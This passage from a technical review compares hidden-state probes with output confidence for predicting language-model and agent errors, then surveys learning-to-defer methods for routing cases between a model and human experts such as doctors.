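Qwen3-Coder's probe lost most of its advantage over output confidence when the programming language changed. Its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67, while that of output confidence stayed at 0.64. The AUROC of gpt-oss's probe fell by a similar amount, but its lead remained large because that model's output confidence was barely better than guessing.

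AUROC fell further when the benchmark changed. The gpt-oss probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.83 there and 0.48 on BigCodeBench. Even a probe trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.51 there, so not all of this drop is a failure to transfer. The failure is clearer in the reverse direction, where the probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.48 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.83 for the probe trained there. Output confidence beat the transferred probe for both models in both directions.

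### Locating the part that controls the answer

An ordinary probe can learn any pattern that accompanies errors in its training data, including patterns that play no part in producing the answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, proposed basing the predictor only on the part of the hidden state that causes the answer, arguing that these features are more likely to keep their meaning after a distribution shift.

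To find that part, a developer runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source. Partway through the base run, the developer replaces some of its hidden state with the corresponding values from the source run and lets the base run finish. If the base now gives the source's answer, the replaced part controls the answer. Because a network spreads such information over many numbers, the method learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix R, and replaces only what lies along them:

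h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

Training adjusts R until the swap produces the intended answer as often as possible.

Counterfactual simulation then uses a new input as the source for several reference inputs and measures how consistently they adopt its answer. The value probe takes less computation. In the coding test, it is a classifier that predicts Yes or No from the learned directions. Its score is |p(Yes) − ½|, so a prediction near the decision boundary counts as doubtful. Neither method needs examples of wrong verdicts to predict whether a verdict is correct, which helps with models that make few errors.

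Huang and colleagues ran their tests mainly on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with five tasks and ten shifts. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds, and the shift replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. On this shift, the better version of counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.86, the value probe 0.78, and an ordinary probe and output confidence 0.63 each. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts. The value probe was usually weaker, and on a task with names in a new language it scored 0.61, below output confidence at 0.77.

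In the coding tests on Qwen3-Coder, both methods scored 0.76 and fell only to 0.73 after a change of language. Averaged over the six pairs of languages, the value probe beat the best non-causal predictor by 0.042, with a 95% margin of 0.021. Campos and colleagues used only six directions, so they checked whether the small number of inputs alone could explain the gain. Probes on random sets of six directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61, against 0.70 to 0.75 for probes on the learned directions.

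For gpt-oss, the value probe did no better than the ordinary probe after the change of language (0.65 against 0.67). In some layers the swap changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet a value probe there did no better than one on random directions. Being able to control the verdict in a layer therefore doesn't mean a probe there can detect whether it is right, since a firm Yes can look the same inside the network whether or not the program works.

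The shifts that Huang and colleagues used may also explain why the method helped more when the programming language changed than when the benchmark did. Their shifts changed details that don't affect the right answer, such as a currency sign. Translating a problem from Python to Java is closer to that than replacing puzzles with library tasks.

### Hard problems or wrong answers

An AUROC computed over many problems can be high even if the predictor ignores the answers. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. An agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools, attempted two software tasks ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the easy task a failure risk of .1 and every attempt at the hard one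 .9 would get a high AUROC, even though it can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

Ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs the success comes from the easy task and the failure from the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair the reverse is true, so it ranks them incorrectly. In the other 18 pairs both attempts come from the same task, so they are ties, which count half. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, but within either task it is 0.5, because the predictor gives every attempt at the same task the same score.

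In general, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across problems)

The weight w is the share of pairs in which both answers belong to the same problem. It is .18 in the example but shrinks as the number of problems grows. In the large collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was below .001, so the pooled figure depended almost entirely on how well a predictor told hard tasks from easy ones.

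Whether this is a defect depends on how the predictor is used. A team deciding which problems need a human check benefits from knowing which ones are hard, but a system that picks the best of ten programs for one problem needs a predictor that can rank those programs, which is what the AUROC within problems measures.

For program correctness after a change of language, Campos and colleagues found pooled AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 across their methods and both models, but only 0.58 to 0.64 within problems. They also tested a probe at the last token of the prompt, which had access only to the problem because Qwen3-Coder had not yet written any code. In the training language, its pooled AUROC was 0.891, compared with 0.886 for the probe that read the finished program. On verdicts, all trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.62 within problems, so the value probe's gain there also came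 mainly from recognising problems on which the model judges badly.

The same confusion affects the probes that David applied to the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) repeated that design and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, close to David's 0.84. Among attempts at the same problem, the probe was indistinguishable from guessing. In a separate set of answers from DeepSeek-R1, a score based only on the success rate of other attempts at the same problem reached 0.873.

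Probes can nevertheless separate right from wrong answers to the same question if they read the finished answer and the task is familiar. Orgad and colleagues had a model answer each question 30 times and used a probe to pick one of the answers. This raised accuracy on all three tasks, with gains of 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer.

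### Correctness or the model's own judgement

Even a probe that responds to the answer may track the model's own judgement of that answer instead of its correctness. This can happen when the probe is trained on correctness labels, because a model usually judges its right answers to be right and many of its wrong ones to be wrong. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by looking at answers that the model had misjudged.

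Lu tested four models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, on two subjects, mathematics and film actors. Each model produced eight answers to every question. Lu selected one right and one wrong answer, asked the model whether it believed each was correct, and kept only the pairs with two clear judgements. The informative cases are right answers that the model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged right. A signal of correctness should score the first group higher, while a signal of the model's judgement should score the second group higher.

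The direction from the average wrong answer to the average right one followed the model's judgement, even though Lu fitted it without judgement labels. In all eight tests from one subject to the other, it tended to rank wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers the model had rejected, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for that reversed order.

Lu then computed two directions. The judgement direction is the average difference between endorsed and rejected answers, taken separately for right and wrong answers so that correctness cancels out. The correctness direction is the average difference between right and wrong answers, taken separately for endorsed and rejected answers so that judgement cancels out. On the other subject, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs between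 0.17 and 0.44, below the chance level of 0.5, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. The pattern was the same on two multiple-choice datasets that Lu had not used for fitting.

Probes may still be useful on ordinary answers, where the model's judgement and correctness mostly agree. Lu selected cases in which any signal that follows the judgement must fail, and tested simple averaged directions instead of probes optimised for one task. But the result suggests that a transferred probe will miss errors the model itself judges correct. In the test by Kumaran and colleagues, a probe that followed Gemma's verdict exactly would have accepted 68% of Gemma's wrong answers. If transferred probes mainly track the model's judgement, that would also explain why they seldom beat output confidence, which reflects much the same judgement.

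### Agents on long tasks

An agent's run may take hours and many thousands of tokens, so a reliable early warning would save a lot of computation and could limit the damage. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), an agent doing software engineering gets its next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of that difference may arise because hard tasks contain many wrong steps.

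Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested early warnings of failure on two open models that had each tried the same 500 software tasks ten times. They trained linear probes on the hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns. Within tasks, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The test on one of the models was large enough to detect an AUROC of about 0.55, so it rules out a strong early signal but not a weak one. On that model, three numbers describing the length of the run so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every checkpoint, but they were also at chance within tasks.

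For agents based on Llama 3 models, a predictor that read the visible steps became more accurate as a run continued, with its within-task AUROC rising from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. It was much less accurate for stronger models. For a 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, it stayed at chance through twenty turns. In a comparison of 17 models, its AUROC was 0.83 on the weakest but 0.44 and 0.49 on the two strongest, so a monitor that worked on an older agent may fail on a stronger replacement.

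They also used recorded runs to calculate how good an early warning would have to be. In the simulation, a monitor could stop a run after five turns, and the system used the saved tokens for other attempts. With a budget of 10 million tokens, stopping runs increased the number of solved tasks only if the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84. With 5 million tokens, it had to be at least about 0.93.

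Knowing which tasks are hard was far more useful. With 2 million tokens, trying the tasks in turn solved 53, and trying them in order of another model's success rate per token solved about 167. But this ranking relied on each task's average token use in the recorded runs, which a developer would not know for a new task.

A web-searching agent's stated confidence is useful for predicting its errors only at the last step. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models answer research questions from three benchmarks and state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the last step. Halfway through, none of the signals they tested exceeded 0.60. Classifiers trained on five signals together did no better than stated confidence at any point.

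Their explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another, so confidence in the abandoned search indicates little about the final answer. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 87% of runs contained such a change, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. In their experiments, restarting low-confidence runs after they finished worked better than intervening during the run. They pooled different questions, so part of the 0.85 may again reflect question difficulty. They did not test probes on hidden states.

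### When a probe is worth more than output confidence

A trained probe has the clearest advantage over confidence when its labelled examples come from the task and format on which it will be used. Campos and colleagues tested probes that predict whether a program is correct. In the programming language used for training, Qwen3-Coder's probe had an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.76 for confidence, and gpt-oss's probe had 0.86, against 0.70. In a different language, Qwen3-Coder's probe had 0.79, against 0.76 for confidence, a difference that was not statistically significant, and both methods had 0.69 for gpt-oss. The AUROC of confidence fell by less than 0.005 after the change of language. An operator with no labels in the new language should therefore start with confidence when deciding which programs to test.

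Verdicts are a partial exception, because after the change of language the probe for gpt-oss still predicted errors much better than the model's confidence, which was a weak predictor. No trained predictor was reliable enough after a change of benchmark to justify the effort.

Other methods that need no labels did not do better than confidence. On LiveCodeBench, EigenScore predicted which problems Qwen3-Coder would solve with an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.88 for confidence. Letting gpt-oss reason before its verdict raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.68 to 0.73, still below the trained predictors in the language they were trained on, and used about 1,100 tokens per program.

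Collecting new labels may take less work than finding a probe that transfers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that 160 labelled questions were enough for a robust direction on trivia, and that 2,560 gave the same performance as 48,540. If other tasks need similarly few, a developer could refit the probe for each new task and set aside some of the labels to compare it with output confidence. If the probe will be used to choose among several answers to one question, the comparison should be made only between answers to the same question. By this measure, confidence was the best predictor of program correctness for Qwen3-Coder after a change of language, with an AUROC of 0.63.

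## Predicting the errors of both the model and a human expert

The scores discussed so far estimate how likely the base model is to be wrong. If the alternative is a person's answer, that estimate isn't enough to choose who should decide, because the person can be wrong too.

| | Model's chance of error | Expert's chance of error | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | .30 | .40 | Keep the model's answer |
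| Case B | .10 | .02 | Defer to the expert |

A system that defers to the expert whenever the model's chance of error is above 20% makes the worse choice in both kinds of case. If the two kinds are equally common, its error rate is 25%, compared with 20% for the model alone and 21% for the expert alone. Choosing whichever of the two is less likely to be wrong in each case would lower the error rate to 16%.

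*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a medical version of case A. A model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should answer despite its low confidence.

### The optimal rule

With η_k again the chance that class k is correct for an input, let a be the chance that the expert is right about that input. If the system answers, its best choice is the most probable class, which is wrong with probability 1 − max η_k. If it defers, the answer is wrong with probability 1 − a. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the lowest error rate comes from deferring when

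a ≥ max η_k

The expert may have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history. In that case a is an average over everything the expert might know about cases with this input. If a is the same for every input, the comparison reduces to Chow's rule, which has a fixed penalty for abstaining.

Consulting an expert also takes the expert's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a cost of α for a wrong expert answer plus β for every consultation. With α = 1 and β = .05, deferring case B has an expected cost of .02 + .05 = .07, which is less than the model's .10. With β = .10, the expected cost rises to .12, so the system should keep the case.

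If the expert has time for only a fixed number of cases, the system should defer the cases where the model's chance of error exceeds the expert's by the most. This follows from the same swapping argument used for abstaining at a fixed coverage.

### Separate predictors for the model and the doctors

The most direct design uses one predictor to estimate the model's chance of error and another to estimate the human expert's. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) tests this on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors grade each photograph from 1 to 5, and patients with grade 3 or higher need to see a specialist. The base model outputs a probability for each grade, and the system refers a patient if the total probability of grades 3 to 5 is above a threshold.

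Both predictors are small networks whose input is the base model's features from the layer before its output. One was trained to predict whether the model's decision matched the doctors' grades. To make training labels for the other, Raghu and colleagues took photographs that at least two doctors had graded, split each photograph's grades into two halves, and recorded whether the halves led to different decisions.

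This second predictor therefore learns how often doctors disagree, which isn't the same as how often they are wrong. If two doctors are independently wrong with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). This is .095 for e = .05 and .42 for e = .30, so disagreement ranks the photographs correctly as long as doctors are usually right. But it is also .095 for e = .95, so a photograph that almost every doctor misreads gets the same score as an easy one. When errors are rare, disagreement is also about twice the error rate, which biases the comparison towards the model.

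The system ranks the photographs by the doctors' predicted error minus the model's. The model alone grades the photographs at the top of the list, and the doctors use the time this saves to grade the rest. If the doctors can give an average of one grade per photograph, automating two thirds of the photographs lets three doctors grade each of the others. If each doctor were independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote of three would be wrong 2.8% of the time.

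Raghu and colleagues tested the system on photographs for which several doctors had agreed on a grade after discussion. The error rate was about 5.5% for the doctors, 4% for the model and 3.5% for the best division of work. The doctors had a lower chance of error than the model on only about 5% of the photographs, so much of the gain may come from the extra grades on the remaining cases. The 3.5% may be slightly too low, because the researchers found the best division by trying different shares on the test photographs.

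Dividing cases by the model's own uncertainty also did better than the model or the doctors alone, but the gain was smaller than with the two predictors. Ranking cases by the true difference in error did much better than either method, so better error predictors could improve the system further.

Ranking the photographs with the two predictors also found a group, 44% of the test set, on which the model made no mistakes. Ranking them by the model's uncertainty found a group of 35%. Such a group matters if people consider a model's error worse than a doctor's, because the model could handle those cases no matter how heavily its errors are weighted. But finding where the group ends requires the correct answers. A run of n cases without an error is also still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

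The result was weaker on a second set of photographs, where half of each photograph's grades served as the correct answer. The error-free groups were smaller, and the model's uncertainty did better than the trained predictors. One of the three training runs had placed two errors in the first 10% of the ranking.

### Training the model and the deferral decision together

Raghu and colleagues trained the base model without regard to which cases the doctors would take. Madras and colleagues instead trained a model together with a gate, a part of the network that outputs the probability of deferring. For each training example the loss is

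(1 − s) × loss of the model + s × loss of the expert

where s is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 otherwise. Training draws s at random with the gate's probability, using a smooth approximation that lets the gradient through. In use, the system defers when the gate's output is above .5. A deferred case adds nothing to the model's loss, so the model can concentrate on the cases it will answer.

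They tested this on two datasets. In one, the system predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, and in the other it predicts a measure of a patient's other illnesses. They had no records of real decisions, so they simulated the expert with a second network that received extra information. For the defendants, this information was whether the person went on to reoffend violently, which reveals the correct answer for those who did. The simulated expert was wrong for 24% of defendants and 16% of patients, compared with 29% and 21% for the model.

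The most informative test made the expert unreliable by reversing 30% of its answers for one group, younger defendants in one dataset and men in the other. The expert then did worse overall than the model. The jointly trained system deferred less often on the group where the expert was unreliable, and it was more accurate at every deferral rate than a system trained only to abstain. Its best versions outperformed both the expert and the model. However, the expert's weakness depended on age or sex, which the gate could read directly from the input, and a real expert's weak points may be harder to find.

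The loss that Madras and colleagues used doesn't always lead to the optimal rule for deferring to the expert, because it compares log losses instead of error rates. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and gives its answers 70% probability, so its expected log loss is .61. An expert who is right 80% of the time but always claims 99% certainty has an expected log loss of .93. Training would leave the case to the model, although the expert makes fewer mistakes.

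### "Defer" as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag removed this problem by treating deferral as one more class. The network has K + 1 outputs, and softmax turns them into p_1, …, p_K for the classes and p_⊥ for "defer". If the correct class is y, the loss is

−log p_y − [expert was right] × log p_⊥

The bracket is 1 if the expert gave the correct answer and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, which pushes the network towards the correct class and away from deferring. When the expert was right, the second term also pushes the network towards deferring, and the two options share the same total probability.

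To find the ideal outputs, average the loss over the possible labels and expert answers for one input:

−Σ_k η_k log p_k − a log p_⊥

Each output p_i appears in a term −w_i log p_i, where the weight w_i is η_k for a class and a for "defer". Since the outputs must sum to one, the minimum is where w_i/p_i is the same for all of them, so each output is proportional to its weight. The weights sum to 1 + a, which gives

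p_k = η_k / (1 + a) and p_⊥ = a / (1 + a)

Suppose the classes have chances of .7, .2 and .1, and the expert is right 80% of the time.

| Output | Weight | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | .7 | .389 |
| Class 2 | .2 | .111 |
| Class 3 | .1 | .056 |
| Defer | .8 | .444 |

"Defer" has the largest value, so the system defers. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the values would be .438 for class 1 and .375 for "defer", and the system would answer. Dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change their order, so a perfectly trained network follows the optimal rule.

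Mozannar and Sontag also offer a version that multiplies the first term by a constant α whenever the expert was right. A value below 1 gives less weight in training to cases the expert gets right, but it also changes the decisions that a perfectly trained system would make. Suppose α is .5, the model's best class has a .8 chance of being correct, and the expert is right 60% of the time regardless of the class. The weight of that class falls to .8 × (.4 + .5 × .6) = .56, which is below the .6 for "defer", so the system would defer even though the model is more likely to be right.

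### An expert who is right 150% of the time

An operator may want to know how reliable the expert is on a case, for instance to subtract the cost of a consultation. Solving the formula for "defer" gives the expert's implied accuracy:

a = p_⊥ / (1 − p_⊥)

For p_⊥ = .444 this correctly returns .80. The ideal output never exceeds .5, but the network's softmax can output any value between 0 and 1, and p_⊥ = .6 would imply an accuracy of .6/.4 = 150%. Verma and Nalisnick pointed out this flaw in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022).

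Converting the output to an implied accuracy also magnifies smaller errors. Near p_⊥ = .444, an error of .01 in the output becomes about .03 in the implied accuracy, and near .5 it becomes .04. The decision is less sensitive because it depends only on which output is largest.

Verma and Nalisnick's fix replaces the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no predictions, each with an output between 0 and 1. There is one prediction for whether each class is correct, and a "defer" prediction for whether the expert is right. Each is trained with its own binary cross-entropy loss, so the ideal "defer" output is a, the probability that the expert is right. In the example, the ideal outputs are .7, .2 and .1 for the classes and .8 for "defer". The system still defers, and the operator can read the expert's accuracy directly from the "defer" output, which can't imply an accuracy above 100%.

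The drawback is that the class outputs no longer have to sum to one. A network might give .7, .4 and .2 for the three classes, which isn't a probability distribution. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-versus-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare. They prove that the new loss leads to the optimal rule and is calibrated, but the proofs assume ideal training, and a finite network can still misjudge the expert.

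### Joint training or a frozen model

A developer can keep a trained classifier fixed and learn only when to defer to the expert. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) call this the two-stage framework in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. Raghu and colleagues' pair of error predictors is an early example. An even simpler version by Madras and colleagues sets two thresholds on a binary classifier's score and defers every case between them. It did about as well as joint training when the expert was accurate throughout, but it could not adapt to an expert who was unreliable for one group, because it uses only the score and not the input.

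Joint training helps most when the model is too simple to fit every case well. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases and a classifier that can draw only a straight boundary. The expert is always right about one group. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the best boundary for both together is wrong on 25% of each. Sending the expert's group to the expert then leaves an overall error rate of 12.5%. A jointly trained classifier can ignore the expert's group and fit the other one. If it is wrong on 5% of that group, the overall error rate is 2.5%.

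This advantage disappears with a flexible enough model and plenty of data, because separately estimating the model's and the expert's chances of being right then also leads to the optimal rule, as Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge.

Joint training also needs more data from the expert, because the loss uses the expert's answer to every training example. Such data are rare. CIFAR-10H, for example, has human answers to CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images but not to its 50,000 training images. A developer with a frozen model can ask the expert about a smaller set. If the expert is wrong 5% of the time, 2,000 answers contain about 100 errors to learn from. This set can include training images, because the expert, unlike the model, has not memorised them.

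Madras and colleagues suggest collecting answers from many people instead of one, since people tend to make similar mistakes. This captures shared weaknesses but misses those specific to the doctor on duty. Dang and colleagues also mention methods that need only some of the expert's answers.

A frozen model is also easier to maintain. If a new doctor replaces the old one, the developer has to refit only the estimate of the doctor's errors. When no expert is available, a jointly trained classifier would have to answer the cases it used to defer, and it may have learned little about them.

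### Experts whose skill drifts

A shift in the inputs can change the error rates of both the model and the doctor. Suppose a new scanner raises the model's error rate from .10 to .35 and the doctor's from .12 to .15. A rule based on the old estimates still leaves these cases to the model, although it should now defer them to the doctor. A predictor of the doctor's errors that reads the base model's features, as in the eye study, can miss the change for the same reason a predictor of the model's errors can.

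An expert's accuracy can also change while the cases stay the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

If the expert's chance of being right, a_t, changes over time but the classification task doesn't, the optimal rule is to defer when a_t ≥ max η_k, where η_k is the probability of class k given the input. Tracking the expert's accuracy helps only if the better choice between model and expert changes. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time all day, and the expert is right 97% of the time in the morning and 80% in the afternoon, with equally many cases in each. A system that ignores time would use the expert's average accuracy of 88.5% and keep every case, for an accuracy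 of 90%. Deferring only in the morning gives 93.5%.

Mou and colleagues built two versions with Mozannar and Sontag's loss. One has a separate "defer" output for each time step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, and its input includes whether the expert's last observed answer was right. In use, the system gets this information only for cases it deferred.

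Their main test used sequences of 50 CIFAR-10 images. They simulated three experts from the records of CIFAR-10H annotators, each of whom had labelled 200 images in a row. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, annotator 1004 collapsed briefly and recovered, and annotator 54 declined more gently. The table gives the whole system's accuracy in percent.

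| System | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| One "defer" output per step | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent network | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent network, no feedback on the expert | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Removing the feedback hardly mattered, so most of the gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern over time. Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' real answers and found similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance. But they had derived each accuracy curve from the same 200 answers they replayed, so the replay doesn't show whether annotator 1004's accuracy would collapse at the same point in another session.

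Drift this strong was also uncommon. Of 2,571 annotators, 18 lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second half of their session, and half of those had failed the attention checks. In a second test, on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues based the expert's drift on a study of radiologists' fatigue over the working week. Drift of a realistic size was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it. With the amplified drift, the recurrent network raised the system's average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836, but they treat this as a stress test.

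The gains shrank when the expert departed from the learned pattern. During a sudden 15-point drop in accuracy, the recurrent network's lead over the system that ignores time fell from 2.2 to 0.7 points for annotator 1004 and from 0.9 to 0.2 for annotator 54. Feedback mattered more here, adding as much as 0.6 points. When the sequence ran ten steps longer than in training and annotator 54 was ten points less accurate than expected, the recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than the system that ignores time. The version with separate outputs reused its last output for the extra steps and kept a small lead.

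In all the simulations, the expert's accuracy depended on the time step and not on the case. The simulations therefore do not reflect that a tired radiologist may still recognise an obvious fracture but miss a faint one.

### Learning whom to ask

A system that seldom defers gets little feedback on its experts and may not notice when one has recovered. Dang and colleagues address this by making the system occasionally try other options. In their setting, cases arrive one at a time, and the available experts can change with each case. The system either names a class or consults one expert. It then learns only whether that choice was right and the cost of any consultation.

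Each class and each expert has a score that is a linear function of the input, and the system usually takes the available option with the highest score. With a small probability γ, it picks an option at random. To keep the updates right on average, the system gives the results of these rare picks more weight by dividing by the probability of the pick. In a test with four classes and three experts, γ was about .03 after 100,000 cases. Each of the seven options then had a chance of about .0045 of being picked at random, so the result of a random pick that did not have the highest score got a weight of about 220. Weights this large make the updates noisy, and a hospital could hardly accept a diagnosis chosen at random.

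The theory bounds the regret, the total cost in excess of that of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. The expected regret over T cases is at most a constant times T^(2/3), so the bound on the average regret per case halves when the number of cases grows eightfold. The proof assumes that one fixed linear rule is optimal for the training loss on every case. An expert's drift fits this assumption only if the input includes something that reveals the drift, such as the time. The relation between inputs and right answers must also stay the same, though the kinds of input may change freely.

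A faster bound, growing with √T, requires one option to have at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score, or 99% for 10,000 cases. A class's score is its chance of being correct, and an expert's score is one minus the expected cost of asking. The class scores sum to one, so an expert cannot have more than half of the total. The faster bound therefore applies only when a class is nearly certain and no expert is worth asking.

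Dang and colleagues also tested the method on 100,000 news articles. Each of the three simulated experts knew two of the four topics and guessed on the others. As the experts' knowledge and availability drifted, the system's accuracy kept rising, and the experts it consulted were usually right.

The most detailed results are for noisy CIFAR-10 images. The experts were three groups of human annotators, whose skills stayed fixed. Dang and colleagues added errors to each group's answers outside its area of knowledge, which left each group with an overall accuracy of about 44%. They compared the method with a rule that keeps the classifier's answer if its confidence is at least .5 and otherwise picks an expert at random.

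| | Learned deferral | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Images deferred | 94.8% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy of expert 1 when consulted | 72.5% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy of expert 2 when consulted | 79.7% | 34.5% |
| Accuracy of expert 3 when consulted | 57.6% | 42.9% |

The method clearly learned which expert to ask about which image. But it deferred almost every image, using about 70% more consultations than the confidence rule to gain 3.7 points of accuracy. The test counted each consultation as .05 of an error. With a weight above about .095, the same decisions would have scored worse than the confidence rule's, although a system trained with that weight would probably have deferred less.
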